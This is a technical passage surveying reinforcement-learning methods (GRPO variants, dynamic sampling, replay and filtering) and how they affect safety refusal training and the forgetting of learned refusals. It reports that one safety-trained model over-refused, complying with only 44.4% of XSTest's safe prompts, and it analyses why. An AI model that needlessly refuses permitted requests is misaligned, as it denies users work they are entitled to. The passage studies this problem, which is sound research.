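The floor of 0.55 keeps even the worst refusal well above compliance. The quality score Q is meant to separate the responses when all of them are refusals. Two refusals with Q at 0.2 and 0.8 earn 0.64 and 0.91, so the model can still learn to refuse better from a prompt it always refuses. Markasserithodi and colleagues say that all-refusal groups gave almost no gradient. That would be true if the scores were identical, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so slight differences in the judge's scores may have had more influence than they suggest.

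The quality score creates no reward variance when the model answers a disguised request every time, because every response gets a reward of 0. Even so, the refusal rate on the disguised requests rose from 0% to 48% during this stage. The model must have refused some of them during sampling, or training on other prompts must have generalized to them.

The second stage made these refusals more reliable. Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled several responses to each disguised request at a temperature of 1.5 and chose the best confirmed refusal. If none of the samples was a refusal, another language model wrote one, so every request had a good answer to train on. They then fine-tuned the model on these refusals, along with its own refusals of plain requests and helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

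The trained model resisted attacks better. Its mean score over five attack methods and two sets of requests fell from 0.479 to 0.272, on a scale from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but it complied with only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and with 8% of those set in harmless contexts such as games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

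The choice of harmless prompts may have contributed to this over-refusal. Markasserithodi and colleagues left harmless prompts out of the GRPO stage because the model already handled them well and they gave almost no gradient, which is the usual reason for dropping mastered prompts. During that stage, nothing in the reward discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests. The harmless prompts in the fine-tuning stage were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, few of which would resemble a disguised harmful request.

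### Sampling until a good response appears

A developer without reference answers can spend more rollouts on prompts with rare successes. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, begin with a different training goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average pass rate p. They maximise the average of log p, whose gradient is

∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p

The factor 1/p gives more weight to prompts that the model usually fails. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

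Multiplying the gradient by 1/p, where p is the probability that a response is good, would not help if every response in a group failed, because the gradient estimate would still be zero. Reinforce-Ada therefore samples in rounds until it has enough good responses. If it stops at the first good response, it needs 1/p samples on average, which matches the weight in the formula. A balanced version continues until it has a set number of passes and a set number of failures. Both versions also stop if they reach a fixed limit.

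The program then selects a small group for the update, with equal numbers of passes and failures if possible. It uses all the samples to estimate the pass rate p̂, and the gradient for the prompt is

g = (1/p̂) × (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − p̂) ∇ log π(aᵢ)

where n is the size of the selected group, and aᵢ and rᵢ are a response and its reward.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, with up to 32 samples per prompt and four responses per update. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 45.3% with ordinary GRPO, 45.9% with dynamic sampling, 46.1% with the version that checks only for passes and 47.6% with the balanced version. GRPO with groups of 16 reached 47.3%. Each training step took 2.8 times as long with the balanced version as with GRPO using groups of four, but only 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter model.

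The main results do not cover prompts that looked hopeless at the start, because the researchers had already removed every problem that the original model failed in all 16 tries. A further test came closer, using 5,000 problems that the model had solved once or twice in 16 tries. When they tested these again, the model failed 984 of them every time. After training, accuracy on those 984 was 34.1% with ordinary GRPO and 36.7% with the balanced version. The model could therefore learn some problems that it had failed 16 times in a row, and most of the improvement came without extra sampling.

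If a model refuses a harmful prompt 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one refusal is 8% with eight rollouts and 28% with 32. Sampling more rollouts would help, but most groups of 32 would still contain no refusal. If the model never refuses the prompt, extra sampling will not produce a refusal.

On a prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time, the version that looks only for passes would stop early and probably miss the rare harmful answer. The balanced version would keep searching for it. In the mathematics experiments, this search meant that the balanced version needed more samples again late in training, when failures had become rare. However, the logarithm gives little weight to making rare failures rarer. Reducing harmful answers from 1% to 0.1% is a tenfold improvement for users, but it raises log p by only 0.009.

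Searching for rare outcomes also finds the judge's rare mistakes. On a prompt that the model always answers, one mistaken "safe" verdict in 32 gives p̂ = 1/32, so the method multiplies the gradient by 32 and strongly reinforces a harmful answer. A developer using this method for safety would need to check these rare verdicts before training on them.

### Changing the conditions under which the model responds

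Higher temperatures can also make responses more varied. *ERPO*, a method from *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adjusts the temperature for each prompt based on that prompt's past results, so that prompts that have stopped giving a training signal may give one again. It improved accuracy in mathematics. On a harmful prompt that the model always answers, a higher temperature might produce a refusal or only more kinds of harmful answer.

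In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the model's chain of thought with unsafe reasoning from another model on some harmful prompts, and with overcautious reasoning on some borderline ones. The model had to recover and give a good answer to earn the reward, and training updated only the part the model wrote itself. A prompt that the model always passes from a normal start may give mixed rewards from a flawed one, which could make it useful for training again.

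Peng and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 borderline prompts and 3,000 mathematics problems. Their method improved safety scores over ordinary DAPO by 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and improved the helpfulness score on borderline prompts by 7.8%. They still used dynamic sampling, so the method reduces the need to drop prompts but doesn't eliminate it. The gains may also come from practice at recovering from bad reasoning, regardless of how many groups had mixed rewards.

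When every response to a harmful prompt fails, a developer might get a mixed group by starting some rollouts with the opening of a safer model's reasoning. Before any of their training, Peng and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the first 200 words of such reasoning, and its share of safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 14% to 51%. Their training, however, used only flawed openings.

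### Learning from a uniform group directly

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, keep uniform groups and replace the zero advantages. Their method, RL-ZVP, reinforces every response in an all-correct group and discourages every response in an all-wrong one. The strength depends on each token's entropy H, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write at that point. The advantage of token t in response i is

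A = α Hᵢₜ if every response is correct
A = −α (maxₖ Hᵢₖ − Hᵢₜ) if every response is wrong

Here α is a scaling factor, unrelated to the exponent in Beacon's theorem, and maxₖ Hᵢₖ is the highest entropy of any token in the response. With α = 0.1 and a maximum entropy of 3, a token with entropy 2 gets +0.2 in a correct response and −0.1 in a wrong one. A token with entropy 0.1 gets +0.01 and −0.29, respectively. This is meant to reinforce the points where the model chose a good line of reasoning, and to avoid suppressing such choices after a failure. Mixed groups keep their usual GRPO advantages.

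In mathematics, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. It also beat dynamic sampling on most benchmarks, even when dynamic sampling used three to five times as many rollouts. The results depended heavily on the details of the formula. On three benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with RL-ZVP and 46.8% with GRPO, but only 46.9% when Le and colleagues gave every token +1 or −1 instead. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.3 also removed almost all of the gain.

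Le and colleagues describe safety alignment as an open challenge for RL-ZVP. Its entropy rule may suit refusals poorly. A model that always refuses a request probably opens with a stock phrase, whose tokens have entropy near zero. RL-ZVP would hardly reinforce that phrase on a harmful prompt, but on a borderline prompt it would penalise the phrase more than the rest of the response, which is useful if the refusal is a mistake. The formula also counts any uniform reward above zero as a success. With graded scores, it would reinforce eight harmful answers that each earned 0.1, so a developer would need a separate threshold for success.

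### What each method would do with the four uniform outcomes

The table shows how each method handles prompts on which the model always behaves the same way. Only Beacon and CHASE have been tested on safety training, so the last two rows are predictions from the formulas.

| Method | Harmful, always refused | Harmful, always answered | Borderline, always answered | Borderline, always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
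| Beacon | Imitates a safe reference | Imitates a safe reference | KL penalty preserves the answers | KL penalty preserves the refusals |
| CHASE | Favours better refusals, then imitates one | Imitates a rare or synthetic refusal | Leaves the prompt out | Leaves the prompt out |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | Searches for a harmful answer | Searches for a safe response | Searches for a refusal | Searches for a helpful answer |
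| RL-ZVP | Reinforces all the refusals | Discourages all the answers | Reinforces all the answers | Discourages all the refusals |

RL-ZVP pushes the model in the right direction in every column, but for the two kinds of failure it only pushes the model away from bad responses, as NGRPO does. Reinforcing refusals on many harmful prompts could also make the model refuse more borderline ones, unless the training data contains enough borderline prompts to balance the effect. Reinforce-Ada teaches the model a good response only if sampling produces one.

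These alternatives help least with borderline prompts that the model always refuses. Beacon's lower reward for unhelpful responses can favour the least unhelpful refusal, but it provides no helpful answer to imitate, and the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its old behaviour. The data from *ThinkSafe* could even reinforce needless refusals. Lee and colleagues sampled responses to harmless prompts without any added instruction and kept those that the safety classifier accepted, which would include needless refusals because they are safe.

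If the model always refuses a prompt labeled harmless, a developer could add an instruction saying that the request is harmless and that the model should answer it. If a judge rates the response as both safe and helpful, it can serve as the reference answer for the original prompt, without the added instruction. The developer should check the label first, because if the request is actually harmful, the refusals were correct and the new reference would teach the model to comply.

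## Updating the filter as the model changes

A prompt's pass rate applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Each GRPO update changes weights that the model uses for all prompts, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others. For example, training the model to answer borderline questions may lead it to start answering one that it used to refuse every time. It may also make the model less reliable at refusing a harmful request that it previously handled correctly. A filter that relies on old test results leaves out both prompts, even though the model could now learn from them.

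### How quickly pass rates go out of date

In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over several epochs (full passes through the training data) of mathematics training. Over 90% of the prompts that gave uniform groups in a given epoch had also done so earlier. But about 20% of the prompts that had once given a uniform group later gave a mixed one. Some of these prompts' pass rates may not have changed, since a prompt with a constant pass rate of 95% gives a mixed group of eight 34% of the time. The 20% also combines prompts the model first failed and later sometimes solved with prompts it first solved and later sometimes failed.

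In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how far several estimates of prompt difficulty were from a model's current failure rate. Even at the same checkpoint, the failure rates from two sets of rollouts differed by about 0.17 on average. The existing estimates, including the failure rate in a prompt's previous group, were off by more than 0.25 (two rollouts in eight), and their errors began to grow after roughly 40 training steps.

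Some filters assume that pass rates mostly rise. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) tests each prompt with a few rollouts and filters prompts with high pass rates more strictly than those with low ones, because prompts typically move from unsolved to solved. When a model's refusal of a prompt weakens, the pass rate falls instead, and a prompt that has fallen to 90% looks like one the model has nearly finished learning.

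### One profile, or a new one when progress stalls

Many developers test their prompts only once. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) kept the mathematics problems that an NVIDIA model solved in one to three of four attempts, which left 9,597 problems for reinforcement learning. Testing 10,000 prompts with eight rollouts each takes 80,000 responses, about as many as 20 training steps with batches of 512 prompts. This adds little compute to a long run, but the filter doesn't account for later changes in the model.

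NVIDIA repeated the test for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It first removed the tasks that the supervised checkpoint always passed, then trained the model until progress levelled off. It then profiled the tasks again with the best reinforcement learning checkpoint and built a new curriculum. NVIDIA does not specify whether the second profile included the tasks removed at the start. If it did not, those tasks could not return to training.

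Waiting for a plateau has another drawback for safety training, because average reward can keep rising as the model improves at mathematics, even while it refuses fewer harmful requests. A developer would need to track reward separately for each category to know when to test again.

### Checks at the end of each epoch

In *SRPO* (2025), the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and code. Nearly half of the groups had identical rewards, mostly because the model kept solving easy problems. The team's remedy, history resampling, records every reward during an epoch and rebuilds the dataset at the end:

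- It drops a prompt if every rollout was correct.
- It keeps a prompt if the results were mixed.
- It also keeps a prompt if every rollout was wrong, because a later version of the model may solve it.

Updating the filter needs no extra rollouts because it uses the ones from training. The paper says that all the prompts the filter keeps have varied rewards, but this is not true of the kept prompts whose rollouts are all wrong.

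With staged training but no history resampling, the model scored 44.3% on AIME 2024 and 38.7% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The final model scored 50.0% and 41.6%. The improvement suggests that history resampling helps, although the runs may also have differed in length.

For harmful prompts, the risk is in dropping those the model passes on every rollout, because *SRPO* describes no way to bring them back. The team sampled 32 rollouts per prompt, which makes it less likely than with eight that they would wrongly conclude the model had mastered a prompt. But a model that answers a harmful request 1% of the time would still pass all 32 rollouts in 72% of tests.

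*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phone apps, describes a similar check after each round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task in the pool several times. The check retires tasks that the model always completes and keeps those with mixed results. It also removes tasks that the model always fails from reinforcement learning and uses the failed attempts as material for supervised training. For harmful prompts, the equivalent is supervised training on reference refusals, as in CHASE. Separate tests require more sampling than reusing the training rollouts, and would double it if each prompt gets one group per epoch.

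### Checks at every step

Dynamic sampling discards groups but not prompts, so whenever a prompt the model has already learned to refuse comes up again, the model must generate another full group of responses. Some developers therefore combine checks at each training step with permanent removal of mastered prompts.

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, did this in mathematics with groups of eight. Their method replaces GRPO's advantages with a loss that makes the best responses more likely relative to the rest. The filter uses ρ, the share of rollouts that earned the highest reward in the group:

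| Value of ρ | Rollouts with the highest reward | What happens to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 7 or 8 | Permanent removal |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 5 or 6 | Skipped for now |
| Above 0, up to 0.5 | 1 to 4 | Used for training |

A single group that happens to have zero reward variance removes a prompt from training permanently. Even a harmful request that the model answers 25% of the time has a 37% chance of being removed on each visit, and about a 90% chance over five visits.

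The algorithm also has a flaw that would matter more in safety training. If all eight responses fail with the same reward, they all share the group's highest reward, so ρ is 1. Read literally, the published algorithm then removes the prompt as mastered, although the paper's text says that difficult prompts can return. A developer who copied the algorithm would permanently remove the harmful requests that the model always answers. Removing a prompt only when its highest reward is a passing one would fix this.

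Zhang and Stratos report an average of 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.8% for DAPO. They found permanent removal sufficient in their setting but did not test it separately. Training lasted only 50 rounds of sampling, so the model had little time to lose what it had learned.

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, says that in preliminary studies, completely removing problems with perfect pass rates made policy updates unstable. The developers instead put these problems in an easy pool and drew from it with a probability of 10%. They report that this stabilised training and made sampling more efficient, but they give no figures for the comparison. Their training still used dynamic sampling, so a problem from the pool affected an update only if the model failed some of the attempts. A safety team would want the same for prompts the model has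 learned to refuse, which would use some rollouts while the model keeps refusing and provide a correction if it sometimes complies.

### Predicting which prompts to skip

Predicting which prompts will give uniform groups can save the rollouts that dynamic sampling uses on them. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this works best when many groups are uniform and prediction takes less compute than sampling them.

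Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, predict the pass rate from the prompt's text. Their method, DEPO, uses a small language model called BERT as the estimator:

1. For the first 100 steps, train the policy with ordinary GRPO and train the estimator to predict each group's mean reward.
2. After that, have the estimator score new prompts before the policy responds to them.
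3. Generate rollouts only for prompts with predicted pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8.
4. Use the results to update both the policy and the estimator.

The estimator also learns to predict how improbable the prompt's text is under the policy, and to rank harder prompts above easier ones. Filtering removed about 41% of the candidates. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO averaged 39.4% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 37.9% for GRPO and 39.8% for DAPO. DEPO took 530 GPU hours, compared with 528 for GRPO and 905 for DAPO.

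DEPO gets no direct results for the prompts it skips. It can detect that the model has become less reliable at refusing a skipped prompt only if the model's behaviour also changes on similar prompts that remain in training. Even then, DEPO would still exclude a prompt whose pass rate it correctly predicted to be 90%. An estimator that reads only the text may also confuse a harmful request with a similarly worded borderline one, though a refusal passes only on the harmful one. Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics and acknowledge that the estimator's errors can cause useful prompts to be discarded.

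Zheng and colleagues use a prompt's own history instead. If its last z groups were all uniform, the chance of sampling it when it next comes up is

P(sample) = pₑᶻ

where pₑ is a base probability. With pₑ = 0.5, the chance is 50% after one uniform group but only about 0.1% after ten. A mixed group resets z to zero. The method, GRESO, has separate base probabilities for mastered and failed prompts and adjusts them during training, aiming for 8.3% of sampled groups to be all correct and 16.7% all wrong. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut the number of rollouts from 13.1 million to 6.3 million and total training time from 178 hours to 88. Accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 57.8% for dynamic sampling. No prompt is ever excluded for good, but a refusal with a long perfect record may not come up again within the run.

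Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, make each estimate less certain as training continues. They treat the log-odds of a prompt's pass rate as a quantity that drifts at random, so it can fall as well as rise. After every update, the variance P of the estimate grows for all prompts:

P ← P + γ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖

Here θₜ − θₜ₋₁ is the latest change in the model's weights, and γ sets how much uncertainty a change of a given size adds. New rollouts reduce the variance again. The program chooses prompts by the expected value of p(1 − p), which is highest for a pass rate known to be 50%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method used 83% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling and had slightly higher accuracy.

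Growing uncertainty is meant to bring neglected prompts back, but it has a limited effect on mastered ones. For a prompt with an estimated pass rate of 95%, the expected value of p(1 − p) rises from about 0.05 to a peak of about 0.08 as the variance grows, compared with 0.25 for a prompt known to pass half the time. The program may therefore not revisit a mastered refusal until it runs short of prompts with moderate pass rates.

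Zhou and colleagues try to keep old results current by giving more weight to stored responses that the present model is likely to write. If w is that weight and r is the reward, the estimated failure rate is

d = Σ w(1 − r) / Σ w

Reweighting the stored responses can correct an estimate based on both passes and failures. But if every stored response to a harmful prompt is a safe refusal, every 1 − r is zero, so d stays zero whatever the weights are, and only new rollouts can show whether the model has started to respond unsafely.

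### Prioritized replay with solved and unsolved pools

Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, keeps mastered and failed problems out of ordinary training but tests them again on a schedule. The priority of every other problem depends on its pass rate p. Fatemi's version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a correct response has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one has −p. The mean squared advantage is then

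p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is the priority. It is 0.25 when half the responses pass, 0.109 when seven of eight pass, and zero when all or none do. The program stores the problems in a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to the highest priority. Training in the experiment worked as follows:

1. Take the four problems with the highest priorities from the heap.
2. Generate eight responses to each, score them and update the model.
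3. Calculate new priorities from a moving average of each problem's pass rate.
4. Move fully solved problems to a solved pool and fully unsolved ones to an unsolved pool. Return the rest to the heap.
5. Every ten steps, retest one problem from the solved pool and three from the unsolved pool. If the results are mixed, return the problem to the heap.

For one batch in every eight, the program chose problems from the heap at random, so low-priority problems still had some chance of being chosen. Problems the model had not yet tried started with a priority of 0.2, lower than that of a problem it had solved in three to five of eight attempts.

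The experiment was a small proof of concept that trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 250 steps on 1,000 math problems. Prioritized replay almost always beat random selection on two benchmarks during those steps, but its performance fluctuated and seemed to level off in a few longer runs. More than 600 problems were never selected because problems with three to five passes kept taking priority.

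No problem entered the solved pool, so the experiment never used the retest that would matter for mastered refusals. The moving average may make entry harder. If the program requires an average of exactly 1, a problem the model has ever failed can approach this value but never reach it. Fatemi suggests a small tolerance, such as treating anything above 1 − ε as solved. For harmful prompts, a developer would have to choose ε carefully, since a wide tolerance would also count a prompt as solved when the model still sometimes answers it.

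### Two prompts through one run

A hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, with 200 steps per epoch, shows how the schedules differ. At the start, the model always refuses both a harmful request for a phishing email and a borderline question about how phishing works. After step 300, because of training on other prompts, it refuses the harmful request only 75% of the time and answers the borderline question 40% of the time. A group of eight responses would contain both refusals and answers 90% of the time for the harmful request and 98% of the time for the borderline question, so GRPO could learn from either prompt.

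The table shows whether each schedule would notice. The pools are assumed to hold 1,000 prompts each.

| Schedule | Extra sampling | Harmful request after step 300 | Borderline question after step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profile that removes both extremes | One test of every prompt | Never sampled | Never sampled |
| New profile when progress stalls | One test per plateau | Sampled only if the test includes removed prompts | Stays in the data if failures were kept |
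| Epoch check that drops only all-correct prompts | None | Never sampled | Sampled within an epoch |
| Dynamic sampling | A full group for each discarded prompt | Sampled within an epoch | Sampled within an epoch |
| Dynamic sampling with permanent removal above 80% | Less than dynamic sampling | Never sampled | Sampled within an epoch |
| Prediction from text | None | Depends on the prediction | Depends on the prediction |
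| Solved and unsolved pools | Four groups every ten steps | 7% chance of a retest | 21% chance of a retest |

If the filter permanently removes both prompts after the first profile, the model gets worse on the harmful request without being corrected, and it cannot learn from its new answers to the borderline question. An epoch check like the one in *SRPO* solves the second problem but not the first, because it drops the harmful request at step 200.

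Both prompts can return from the pools, but slowly. Between steps 300 and 1,000, the program makes 70 retests from the solved pool and 210 from the unsolved pool. If each prompt's place in the queue is random, this gives the chances in the table. A simple epoch check works better for the borderline question.

Returning a prompt to the heap does not guarantee that the model will train on it either. If the harmful request passes six of eight rollouts in its retest, its priority is 0.19, or 0.11 if it passes seven, which puts it behind every prompt the model has not yet tried. The random batches would eventually include it, but in Fatemi's setup they select only one prompt every two steps on average, so with 1,000 prompts in the heap the average wait would be about 2,000 steps. A developer could avoid this wait by training on the mixed group from the retest immediately, or by giving extra priority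 to harmful requests that the model no longer refuses consistently.

### How many retests a solved pool needs

At one solved retest every ten steps, covering a pool of 1,000 prompts takes

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 steps

Fatemi's 250-step run was long enough for only 25 such retests, or 2.5% of a pool this size. The unsolved pool gets three retests at a time, so going through it once takes about 3,333 steps. These figures assume that the program always retests the prompts that have gone longest without a test, as Fatemi suggests. If it chose prompts at random, about 37% of the solved pool would still not have been retested after 10,000 steps.

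If the model starts refusing a filtered prompt less reliably at a random time, the prompt would wait 5,000 steps on average for its next retest. If the model still refuses 90% of the time, a retest with eight rollouts has a 43% chance of seeing only refusals, and the prompt then waits another 10,000 steps. Retesting would detect a widespread loss of refusals much sooner. If 10% of the pool had changed enough to give mixed results, it would find the first such prompt after about 100 steps on average.

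The number of retests should therefore grow with the pool. Retesting each of 1,000 solved prompts once every 250 steps would take four retests per step. That would double the sampling in Fatemi's experiment, where each batch had four problems, but add less than 1% to a batch of 512. *MiMo* samples its easy pool far more often. If a tenth of each 512-prompt batch comes from the pool, 1,000 draws take about 20 steps. Frequent review need not slow new learning, since *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) found no delay when review replaced about 2% of the training prompts.

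Fatemi tests three unsolved problems for every solved one, and GRESO allows twice as many all-wrong groups as all-correct ones. Zheng and colleagues chose GRESO's ratio on the intuition that a more capable model gains more from exploring hard problems. This is reasonable for mathematics, where the aim is to solve new problems, but in safety training, forgetting a refusal can do as much harm as never learning it. Mastered harmful prompts therefore need at least as many retests as failed ones. They also need their own pool, because if they shared one with 9,000 solved mathematics problems, covering it at one retest every ten steps would take 100,000 steps.

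## How filtering can hide the loss of refusals the model had learned

Retesting mastered prompts is worthwhile only if a model can stop refusing requests that it used to refuse every time. Updates from other prompts can weaken these refusals whether or not a filter has removed the requests, because a group of responses with identical rewards produces no reward gradient in ordinary GRPO either.

Filtering matters once the model starts refusing a request less reliably. If it now refuses 90% of the time, 57% of groups of eight responses include at least one that is unsafe. Ordinary GRPO would train on those groups and push the refusal rate back up. If a filter has permanently removed the request, the model gets no correction, the developer sees no sign of the change, and any KL penalty on that request is also lost.

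| | Ordinary GRPO | Dynamic sampling | Permanent removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts can weaken the refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer can see the change | Yes | Only partly, if the charts omit uniform groups | No |
| The reward corrects the model once a group is mixed | Yes | Yes | No |
| A KL penalty applies to the prompt, if the recipe has one | On every visit | Only when the group is mixed | No |

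The columns for ordinary GRPO and dynamic sampling assume that the prompt comes up again. In a run with only one epoch, it doesn't.

### How training on other prompts changes mastered behaviour

In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of forgetting in mathematics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 responses per prompt. After each training step, they sampled new responses to the problems the model had just solved 16 times out of 16. Accuracy on those problems fell to about 95%, which they attribute to updates from other prompts.

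Some of this drop would occur even without an update, because a model can pass 16 times in a row by luck. If all true pass rates were equally common, problems with 16 passes out of 16 would have an average true pass rate of 17/18, or 94%, so luck alone would produce a drop of about 6 points. Real pass rates cluster near 0 and 1, so luck probably explains a smaller drop than that. Liao and colleagues would have needed a second sample from the unchanged model to tell luck from forgetting.

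Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, provide clearer evidence, although their model lost the habit of answering rather than refusing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions with a method related to GRPO. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost points, and declining earned 0. The training data included many questions the model usually got wrong.

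Che and colleagues also tracked 500 questions outside the training data that the model usually got right. Within ten updates, the median probability that it would answer one of these fell from 100% to under 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the facts. In a second run, they switched off the rewards for the difficult questions and kept everything else the same. The median then stayed at 100%, so those rewards had caused the drop.

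Che and colleagues chose the training mixture to produce this effect, and the model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or decline. The experiment therefore shows that rewards on some prompts can quickly undo a reliable behaviour on others, but not how often this happens in ordinary safety training.

### ReMind: reviewing mastered prompts

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* studies forgetting within a single GRPO run in the most detail. Its tasks were visual and mathematical reasoning, with no refusals. It uses the term correct-set turnover for the way a model masters some problems while losing others. If M is the set of problems mastered at step t, the retention rate after Δ more steps is

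Retention = |Mₜ ∩ Mₜ₊Δ| / |Mₜ|

Average accuracy can stay level while a model forgets how to solve some problems, as long as it learns to solve about as many others. In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve problems with images. Its validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

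In a run that reviewed mastered problems, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) produced both correct and incorrect responses, counting repeat reviews of the same problem separately. Like the figure from Liao and colleagues, this doesn't establish that the model had forgotten anything, because a model with a constant pass rate of 97% would also give mixed results in 22% of groups of eight. Even so, a fifth of the reviews provided a training signal for GRPO.

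A controlled comparison provides better evidence that the timing of reviews matters. Starting from the same checkpoint, one run reviewed a set of mastered problems immediately, and others waited 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer a run waited, the further its retention fell below that of the first run. Luck in the original test can't explain this, because all the runs used the same problems. The gap may come from both forgetting in the delayed runs and further improvement in the run that reviewed immediately.

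The review method, ReMind, keeps a queue of mastered problems:

1. When the model solves a new problem in all eight attempts, add the problem to the end of the queue with a probability of 25%.
2. Every fifth step, fill up to 10% of the batch with problems from the front of the queue, in place of new ones.
3. Generate fresh responses to these problems and include them in the GRPO update as usual.
4. If all eight responses are correct, remove the problem from the queue. Otherwise, return it to the end.

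Reviews made up about 2% of the training prompts and 3% of the running time. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks with images.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25% |
| GRPO, reviewing random problems from all those seen | 62.92% |
| GRPO, reviewing random mastered problems | 62.40% |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06% |
| DAPO | 61.02% |
| DAPO with ReMind | 64.46% |

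ReMind raised accuracy by 3.81 percentage points over GRPO and 3.44 over DAPO. The gain over DAPO is more relevant to filtering, because DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all the same. Three more runs of GRPO with ReMind averaged 64.18%, so the result is repeatable, although the GRPO baseline comes from a single run.

Reviewing problems chosen at random from all those seen gave 2.67 of the 3.81 points, or 70% of the gain. Most of the benefit came from showing the model old problems again, and less from tracking which ones it had started to fail. A developer could get much of the benefit without maintaining a queue by mixing a small random share of old prompts into each batch.

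ReMind would need changes for harmful prompts. It stops tracking a problem after one perfect review, but a model that refuses a request 95% of the time has a 66% chance of refusing in all eight rollouts. Requiring three perfect reviews in a row would lower that chance to 29%. In the original experiment, the model failed at least one of 16 new attempts on 11.5% of the problems that had left the queue by step 200. A model trained with ordinary GRPO did so on 15.3% of the same problems.

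Returning such problems to the queue did not help in mathematics, where average accuracy was 63.78%, probably because the extra reviews displaced more useful ones. A safety team may still prefer the extra reviews, since one harmful answer can matter more than a slightly lower average score.

### Why statistics from the surviving groups miss the loss

Many training programs chart the average reward of the groups used in the update. With dynamic sampling, these are only the mixed groups. If the model passes a prompt with probability p, the average pass rate in the mixed groups is

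(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

The numerator excludes the groups in which every response passes, and the denominator is the chance that a group is mixed. The table gives the results for groups of eight.

| True refusal rate on harmful prompts | Average in mixed groups | Share of groups that are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 87% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 87% | 8% |
| 95% | 85% | 34% |
| 90% | 82% | 57% |
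| 75% | 72% | 90% |

A mixed group of eight has at most seven safe responses, so the average refusal rate across mixed groups cannot exceed 87.5%. If the true refusal rate falls from 99.9% to 95%, harmful answers become 50 times as common, but this average falls by only about two points. Normal variation between batches could easily hide a drop that small.

The charted refusal rate can even rise while the true rate falls. Suppose a model always refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and refuses the other 10 in 60% of rollouts, so its true refusal rate is 96%. Later it refuses those 10 in 80% of rollouts but always answers 10 prompts it used to refuse, and the true rate drops to 88%. The average in the mixed groups still rises from 59% to 76%, because the 10 lost prompts now produce only unsafe responses and the filter discards their groups.

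The share of mixed groups is more informative, but it would also miss those 10 prompts, since their groups went from all-safe to all-unsafe. To catch both cases, a developer needs to count all-safe, mixed and all-unsafe groups separately before discarding any. Prompts that a filter has permanently removed produce no new responses to count.

### The lost KL penalty

A KL penalty still applies to a group whose responses all get the same reward. If the reference model refuses the request, the penalty discourages the trained model from drifting towards answering it. Dropping the group removes this protection.

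Dynamic sampling also weakens the KL penalty across the whole run. Che and colleagues prove that discarding uniform groups and sampling replacements leaves the expected reward gradient per rollout unchanged. But each update then takes more rollouts, and the penalty applies once per update. If a quarter of groups are mixed, the penalty applies a quarter as often for the same number of rollouts. Over the same amount of sampling, the rewards therefore move the model as far as before, while the penalty does less to keep it near the reference model.

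How much this matters depends on the penalty's weight. Let v be the log-odds that the model refuses, ln(p / (1 − p)), and v₀ the log-odds for the reference model. Che and colleagues treat the choice between answering and declining as a single yes-or-no decision, for which the gradient of the KL divergence is

p(1 − p)(v − v₀)

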